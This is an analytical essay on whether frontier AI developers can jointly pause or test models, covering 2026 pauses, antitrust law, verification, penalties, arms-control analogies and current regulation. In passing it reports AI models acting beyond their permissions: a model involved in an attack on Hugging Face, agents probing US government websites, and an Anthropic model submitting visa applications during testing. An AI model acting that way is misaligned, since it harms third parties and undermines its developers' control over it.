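Amodei hopes that developers will adopt each other's better practices without promising to. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The effect also seems more likely for practices that attract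 staff with little sacrifice than for a long delay, which could make a company lose its lead.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause certain training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, mostly after incidents involving their own models.

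After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted its researchers' access to it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Holland & Knight, it also slowed its broader development work and paused both its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites.

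Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. The company wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Government action forced some of the year's delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. These delays show that a government can stop a release, but they provide little evidence of whether either company would have held back voluntarily.

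In November, by contrast, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work, and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

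Anthropic also said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company also paused new frontier releases until it became better at detecting misuse.

There is little evidence that rivals matched these steps, except that OpenAI matched the promise to admit evaluators. Neither company's pause seems to have led another developer to announce a similar one. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If that is right, Google was still releasing models quickly, but this doesn't show that it refused to match Anthropic, because Amodei didn't announce the delay until his essay of November 30.

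Rivals could have learned of the delay sooner. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus for investors, filed on October 26, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". But Anthropic listed it among the risk factors, where a company warns investors about things that might hurt profits, and did not invite rivals to do the same. A developer that wants its pause to start a joint one should announce the pause before or as it begins, and say what it hopes others will do.

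Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to confirm more, but only if their access covers the old and new training schedules.

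Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on November 19. The share price rose about 7% on the day of the November essay. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives no sign that they expected a large loss from it.

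### What a pause reveals about willingness

A developer that pauses after its own model has attacked someone may only be protecting itself. It risks lawsuits, lost customers and government action, and it may not understand the model well enough to use it. A developer with the payoffs of the dilemma version would have the same reasons to pause.

Suppose 95% of willing developers would pause after such an incident, and so would 80% of unwilling ones. A rival that was 50% sure that a developer was willing should be only 54% sure after seeing it pause. A refusal would be much stronger evidence, since only 5% of willing developers would refuse, compared with 20% of unwilling ones. The rival's confidence would fall from 50% to 20%.

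A pause without an incident can be stronger evidence of willingness than a pause after one. If 40% of willing developers but only 10% of unwilling ones would delay a model as a precaution, seeing the delay raises a rival's confidence that the developer is willing from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, but a pause without an incident should still be the stronger evidence if most pauses after incidents are due to fear of lawsuits and lost customers.

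For this reason, Anthropic's November delay is better evidence than OpenAI's July pause. It is still ambiguous, because a company that planned to race would also want to stop thieves from copying its best model. The time spent on alignment is more informative to rivals, but Anthropic hasn't said how much of the six-week delay that was.

Even a costly precaution doesn't show how a developer will respond to its rivals. Evidence of that would be a developer pausing after a rival's incident, or extending a pause because a rival had joined it. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them". If several companies with no incidents of their own had stopped similar training in July and resumed together, that would have been good evidence of conditional cooperation.

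The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that an executive can halt a training run against the wishes of investors and staff, which a rival may doubt. The companies also learned something about what they lose by stopping. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If Anthropic did well despite that loss, it may judge the payoff from testing when rivals do not to be higher than it once feared.

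Amodei's November essay leaves it unclear what Anthropic would do if everyone else stopped. In January, he said he would prefer a pause if everyone paused. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone decides when it applies.

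thezvi takes the first of these reasons to be about an American pause that China didn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei said no, his rivals would learn that he wants slower progress but no stop, and they could look for an agreement on pace. If he said yes, the remaining obstacles would be trust and verification.

### Why a joint pause can look like a cartel

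Developers that agree to slow down together may also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, which means limiting the production, development or availability of a product. Felstead points out that a joint pause has exactly the form of an output restriction, since competitors agree to stop developing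 and releasing models.

An agreement to test models is less obviously an output restriction than an agreement to stop training them. But testing is of little use unless developers will delay models that fail, and competitors who promise each other such delays are again agreeing on when to release products. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would be much easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't give a developer willing to slow down the assurance it most needs, that its rival won't use the delay to get ahead.

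A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional association's rule forbidding engineers to compete on price when bidding for work. The association argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Competition law is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, so a court might not accept that competition is too dangerous in one industry.

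Felstead sees some merit in the view that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the people who would suffer it neither buy nor sell AI. A court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts when a model fails a test. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, class actions, suits by state attorneys general, and treble damages (three times the loss the court finds).

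Suppose two developers with the payoffs of the standing example agree to test, and each faces a 5% chance of damages worth 10 on the same scale if both keep the agreement. Joint testing is then worth 3.5 instead of 4, which raises the threshold belief from 2/3 to 80%. If the court triples the damages, joint testing is worth 2.5, less than the 3 a developer gets from cutting alone. Both developers would still rather test together than cut together, but the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Even a small chance of a lawsuit can therefore stop an agreement from being self-enforcing.

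### The evidence that makes a pause credible

A Section 1 case requires an agreement. A developer that independently decides to pause hasn't made one, even if it hopes others will follow. But Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Measures that assure developers their rivals will pause can also be evidence of an agreement between competitors. Commitment is the most obvious example, because a signed promise to pause is also a written record of the agreement. If developers must notify each other when a model fails a test, their messages show competitors sharing product plans. Verification reports on whether each company kept to the terms show that terms existed. If a developer that resumes early has to pay a fine or leave an industry body, it is hard to argue that each company was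 deciding for itself.

Common knowledge of intentions creates a similar difficulty. For two developers to be confident of each other, each should know that the other has accepted the plan and knows that both have accepted it. A plaintiff would try to prove something close to this in court. The developers could keep their intentions vague to reduce the legal risk, but then neither could rely on the other. Public statements are probably safer than private ones, because anyone can see what the companies said. But if one company offered to slow down and a rival publicly accepted, that might still look like an agreement.

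The risk differs among the four versions of coordinated pausing, in which developers pause similar work when one company's model fails a test. The table is based on Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low | Each developer decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | High | Competitors commit to restrict output, which may be illegal per se |
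| Mutual auditor | Between the two | Each developer contracts separately with the auditor, but one developer's failed test stops the others' work |
| Required pausing | Very low | Developers that obey a law aren't conspiring |

The voluntary version is legally safe for the same reason that it gives rivals little assurance. The mutual auditor gives them more assurance but is legally riskier. Each developer could sign a contract with the auditor, promise its rivals nothing, and say that it had only hired someone to test its models. But it would be signing because it expected the others to sign, and a court might consider how the contracts work together.

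Fear of the law may already limit smaller forms of cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the models were already public. Felstead suggests the companies may have worried about how regulators would see work on unreleased models. If so, the law discouraged them from sharing evidence while it could still have changed a release. They may also have wanted to protect their secrets, and it isn't known which reason mattered more.

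Besides antitrust, Holland & Knight warn developers about trade secrets, export controls, duties to shareholders, and who would be liable if something went wrong. The duties to shareholders may constrain Anthropic more now that it has sold shares to the public, although it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to consider more than profit.

### Guidance, exemptions and laws

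The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the antitrust laws, could reduce the uncertainty without a new statute. They used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work among AI developers. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason.

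Guidelines would remove only some of the risk, because they don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific plan before anyone carries it out. This takes more work, but the developers would have to write down what would trigger a pause, how long it would last and how to check it, which they need to settle anyway.

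Congress could offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of treble damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, provided they are transparent, temporary and open to review. In the numerical example above, limiting damages to actual losses would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, with a threshold of 80%.

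The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 takes a narrower approach, letting companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would let developers warn each other about dangerous models. It wouldn't let them agree on what to do next, but in the standing example a reliable warning might be enough, because each willing developer could see the danger, know that its rivals had seen it, and decide on its own to stop.

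Amodei wants developers to have more freedom to coordinate than this. In a footnote that Holland & Knight quote, he suggests that some coordination could go ahead "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

Critics of the waiver worry about who would use it. In a reply to the essay that the Los Angeles Times quotes, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel and argues that costly rules would keep out new companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse and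 says companies can hold safety talks without one.

The critics' concern is valid even if Amodei is sincere, because the largest developers would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone and preserved the current ranking, whether or not it made AI safer. An exemption could guard against this by covering only delays that follow a failed test, provided that an outside evaluator confirms the failure and the delay has an end date that only a regulator can extend. Felstead, who favors protection for safety work, also opposes a general exemption.

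A law that required pauses would avoid most of the antitrust problem. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. His November proposals add embedded evaluators and limits on speed. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

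Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal standards, the Los Angeles Times reports, but said that OpenAI could begin to address safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption. Much safety testing requires neither, because a developer can lengthen its own tests, publish the results, give evaluators access and hold back a model that fails, all without promising its rivals anything.

Such steps could achieve quite a lot in an assurance game. One developer can announce a pause, let evaluators confirm it, and wait to see whether others follow. If they do, their decisions may count as legally independent even though the developers were responding to one another. But the first developer risks being the only one to stop, and it can't lawfully reduce that risk by getting a binding promise beforehand. Altman's view is therefore most convincing for precautions a developer is willing to take alone,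 and least convincing for a long pause that it would accept only if its rivals paused too.

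## Can verification replace external enforcement?

Verification can replace external enforcement if a developer's only reason not to test is doubt that its rival will. In the running example, A tests once it is more than 2/3 sure that B will, so a reliable inspection of B can be enough without any threat of punishment, provided B learns as much about A. If B plans to cut, a good inspection should reveal that too, and A can also cut instead of getting 0.

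In the dilemma version, a developer gets 5 by cutting alone, so it would still rather cut when it knows its rival is testing. Verification helps there only if it leads to a penalty for cutting, either from a court or from rivals' later responses.

### How large must a penalty be?

In a single play of the dilemma version, verification alone does not remove the incentive to cut, because a developer still gains 1 by cutting when its rival tests. If inspectors catch cutting 80% of the time and a court then imposes a penalty *P*, the expected penalty is 0.8*P*, so *P* must be at least 1.25 to cancel that gain. When the rival cuts, a developer gains 2 by cutting too, so *P* must be at least 2.5 to remove the incentive whatever the rival does.

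| Chance of catching a developer that cuts | Minimum penalty if the rival is certain to test | Minimum penalty whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 |

Between these two minimums, the penalty turns the dilemma into an assurance game.

Mistaken accusations raise the penalty needed. If the inspector also accuses one honest developer in ten, developers who test still face an expected penalty of 0.1*P*, which leaves only 0.7*P* to discourage cutting. The minimum penalty rises from 1.25 to about 1.43, and honest developers lose an average of 0.14 each to undeserved fines.

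A regulator can make up for weak inspection with larger fines, but only to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has. Enforcement therefore depends on verification at least as much as the reverse. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly says that regulation will have less power unless companies develop scientifically valid ways to measure their models.

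If inspectors publish what they find, a developer that cuts testing may lose customers, staff or insurance cover. A loss worth 1.25 would have the same effect as a court fine of that size. But customers may not care about the tests that matter most. A company that buys a model to write software has little reason to switch because the developer didn't test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

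### Retaliation in place of a fine

If the developers expect to meet again, verification can work by triggering a response from the rival. Under a grim trigger (test until the other cuts, then cut forever), a developer whose rival would respond to a cut in the next round keeps testing in the dilemma version if its discount factor *δ* is at least 1/3.

Suppose instead that the detection lag, the time before rivals learn of a developer's change of course, lets a cheat get 5 for *k* rounds before payoffs fall to 2. Testing is then at least as good as cutting when

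4 ≥ 5 − 3*δ*<sup>*k*</sup>,

which means that *δ*<sup>*k*</sup> must be at least 1/3. With a lag of two rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.58, and with four rounds at least 0.76. The developer with a *δ* of 0.72 from the earlier example would keep testing if its rivals responded after three rounds, but would cut if they took four.

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. A developer with a *δ* of 0.72 loses about 5.1 in future cooperation when its rival finds out it has cut, so a 20% chance of discovery in each round is just enough to outweigh the gain of 1 from cutting. If *δ* is only 0.5, the loss is 2 and inspectors have to catch half of all violations.

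Unlike a fine, retaliation deprives the developer that retaliates of the benefits of joint testing, and it puts the public at more risk because that developer tests less. False alarms also do more harm than with fines. If inspectors wrongly accuse each honest developer in one round out of ten, a grim trigger ends cooperation after about five rounds on average, even though nobody cheated. Developers could retaliate for a few rounds and then start testing again, but this would be a weaker deterrent.

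### Trading trust for enforcement

Enforcement is useful even in the standing example, because it reduces the trust that developers need. Let *F* be the expected penalty for cutting, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Testing still pays 4*p*, while cutting pays *p* + 2 − *F*. Testing is better when *p* is above

(2 − *F*)/3.

With no penalty, the threshold belief is 2/3. Each 0.3 of expected penalty reduces the trust a developer needs in its rival by ten percentage points, so an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/2, and one of 1 lowers it to 1/3. At 2, the threshold reaches zero, and a developer tests whatever it believes about its rival.

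A penalty helps most when there are many developers. Without one, a developer that needs all four rivals to test, and treats their choices as independent, must be about 90% sure that each will. An expected penalty of 0.5 reduces this to 84%, and a penalty of 1 reduces it to 76%. Verification can raise a developer's confidence, and a modest penalty lowers the confidence it needs, so neither has to be very effective on its own.

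In the dilemma version, trust can replace only part of the penalty, because a developer that completely trusts the others still gains 1 by cutting. Someone who believes that developers face the standing example can reasonably accept a fine too small to work in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Begin now or wait for a law?

Developers that are willing to test but unsure of each other have good reasons to start testing without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in evaluators within about two months of promising to, whereas New York's law on frontier AI takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. Lawmakers can also learn from early testing which tests find problems and what access inspectors need before writing either into a statute. If several large developers already test thoroughly, they may have less reason to fight a law that requires it.

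Voluntary verification doesn't make a developer test if it would rather cut testing, but a large enough penalty does. Penalties can also reassure rivals that don't know which developers are unwilling to test.

A law can also bind companies that haven't joined an agreement, including ones that don't exist yet, whereas the White House accord covers only its six signatories. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, also quoted by The Times of Israel, suggests that governments could hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit their access to the electricity and water that data centers need. These measures would also apply to new companies, except in countries that didn't adopt them.

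Enforcement may also help by creating common knowledge. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. Most drivers needed no threat of a fine, because each expected the others to switch and it was safest to do the same. A law that requires testing from a certain date could coordinate willing developers in the same way, because each would know the date and the penalty and know that its rivals knew them. In the global-games example, a penalty slightly above 0.5 was enough to make both developers test. But if a regulator never inspects or fines anyone, that will also become common knowledge.

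The main worry about regulation is that it may protect the largest companies from competition. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". A testing program that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a newcomer that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but the company that the others fear may be a small one with a powerful model.

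Voluntary agreements can protect large companies too. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and no newcomer is part of the group. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". The danger of entrenchment is therefore a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and whom they cover, whether or not a government enforces them. Entrenchment is a stronger objection to rules that require an expensive process than to rules that require a result, such as a model that won't help build a weapon.

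### Treaties without a court

States have long made agreements with no higher authority to enforce them, so arms control provides some evidence of what verification can do alone. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and for 13 years kept watch outside one missile factory in each country.

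The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but its ban on the missiles had no end date. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and American officials believed the tests had begun as early as 2008. They later explained that Russia had fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some purposes, and over short distances from a mobile one. Together, these tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

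The United States spent five years trying to change Russia's behavior through diplomacy and sanctions, then withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China had never been bound by the treaty and was building such missiles. The inspections worked well while both governments wanted to get rid of the missiles. Once Russia apparently wanted them back, detecting the violation didn't undo it, and the main threat the United States had left was to end the agreement.

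The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons program, partly through a civilian organization, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's government did not acknowledge the leak until 1992.

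Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet inspection team. By his account, his superiors wanted the team to report evidence of weapons anyway. Earlier inspections might have reassured some of the scientists, who thought they were only keeping up with the Americans. It is less clear that inspections would have stopped leaders who wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. Inspectors also can't easily tell weapons research from vaccine research.

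Both histories fit the case-by-case answer fairly well, but two treaties are a small sample. Most parties to the convention also seem to have complied without inspections. Many probably saw little use for biological weapons. The United States renounced its own in 1969, before the convention existed and without waiting for the Soviet Union.

The comparison between arms treaties and agreements among AI companies fails in two ways. A government can fine a company, search its offices or stop it from selling a model, so companies lack an enforcer only if lawmakers decide not to provide one. Employees can also move to a rival or report misconduct to a regulator much more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. These differences suggest that agreements between developers in one country could be easier to uphold than arms treaties.

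Other differences make the developers' problem harder. A new missile takes years to build and its test flights are visible from far away, while a developer can cancel a week of tests in one meeting. States also watch each other with satellites and spies, and companies can't lawfully do the same. The INF Treaty had two main parties, while a company nobody thought to include in an agreement can join an AI race within a few years. Arms control is a closer guide to an agreement between American and Chinese developers, since no court can give orders to both.

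### Why a pause gets harder to verify

Even good inspectors may have less and less time to catch a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop making AI more capable while continuing safety research. No higher authority enforces the agreement, so if monitors find that one country has secretly resumed capabilities work, the other can only respond by resuming too. That response makes a difference only if it comes before the violator has gained a decisive advantage.

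In the main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up would take longer than six months because at first about 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

The pause stops research on capabilities, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research gets twice as fast when computing power quadruples. A country that breaks the agreement after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that broke it on the first day. It needs less time to make the same progress, even though the gap between the countries looks unchanged from outside.

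Monitors who take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but too slow if it began a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up. The table gives the follower's catch-up time at other dates and the value of cooperation to each country after it pays for enough monitoring to deter a violation.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret violator needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
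|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a prisoner's dilemma. Before monitoring costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time and 1 if the rival does. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

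To keep that chance at 32% as the time available shrinks, the countries have to look harder each month, which costs more. Cooperation is worth at most 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the assumed prices, the cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, monitors could still deter a violation, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

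If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last through month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, cooperation couldn't start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would come at month 10.9. The model implies that a cap on new chips would keep this limit from approaching, since it approaches only because computing power keeps growing. Gan also suggests restarting earlier, tightening the standard for detection over time, or requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the example, matching the leader's safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5 because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

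Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. On the first day, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such a pair can't support an agreement at the baseline cost, but could start one if monitoring cost half as much. This is discouraging for American developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart.

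Retaliation can also fail when racing is very dangerous. In most of Gan's examples, racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. Under the risks in the scenario behind the model, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to resume becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. At the baseline cost, cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. An outside penalty would avoid this problem because imposing it doesn't restart the race.

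The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs and has no evidence for the value countries place on control. The model also treats a temporary lead as a decisive advantage. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. The general argument doesn't depend on the exact dates. If computing power grows during a pause, inspectors who were fast enough at the start may later be too slow.

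The length of a pause matters less when an agreement covers only testing, because developers waiting for test results stop for weeks instead of years. It matters more if a model fails its tests and nobody can repair it quickly, because every rival is then more tempted to resume as its data centers grow.

### The law in December 2026

Several governments now enforce some testing requirements. These laws differ in how demanding they are and in the penalties developers risk by ignoring them.

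| | What it requires of testing |
|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them by up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce serious risks |
| California | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model |
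| New York (from January 1, 2027) | Similar to California, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| Illinois | Safety audits |
| White House accord | No legal duty; six companies say they will monitor their models and hire outside auditors |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, so an 80% chance of paying that fine is an expected penalty of $1.2 billion. That could outweigh the gain from cutting some tests, though perhaps not the gain from winning a race. The duties cover models that developers put on the European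 market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

California's law, in force since January 2026, mostly makes developers keep their own promises. It doesn't require particular tests, but a large developer that ignores its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives rivals fairly prompt notice when a developer lowers its standards, which is useful in an assurance game even if nobody is fined. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but rivals don't see these.

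New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If cutting some tests brought in an extra $100 million, a $3 million fine would barely reduce the temptation. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the American state laws therefore seem too weak to make an unwilling developer test, unless bad publicity costs it much more than the fine.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois requires safety audits and that California adopted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. Of these, the audit requirement comes closest to enforced verification, because the law compels a developer to let someone check. How much rivals learn from an audit depends on what the auditors examine and publish.

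The White House accord has the widest support among large American developers, but it has no enforcement. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring covers threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord says only that companies "should" adopt these layers. It has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding".

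CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on dates. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. These promises are clearer than those the chief executives made in September, because outsiders can tell whether a company has hired an auditor. They still don't specify how much testing is enough or whether a bad result would delay a release.

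The government has other ways to pressure the signatories. In October, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms. The directive followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is also investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an outside audit might therefore get into legal trouble, even though the accord does not require one.

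The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its recommendations into law later. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and stronger internal risk management, and Crowell & Moring point out that the bill shares many of the accord's principles. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, a signatory that fails to hire an auditor by December 31 breaks no federal testing law. Its rivals could still notice, because the signatories also agreed to announce by that date how they will implement their internal controls.
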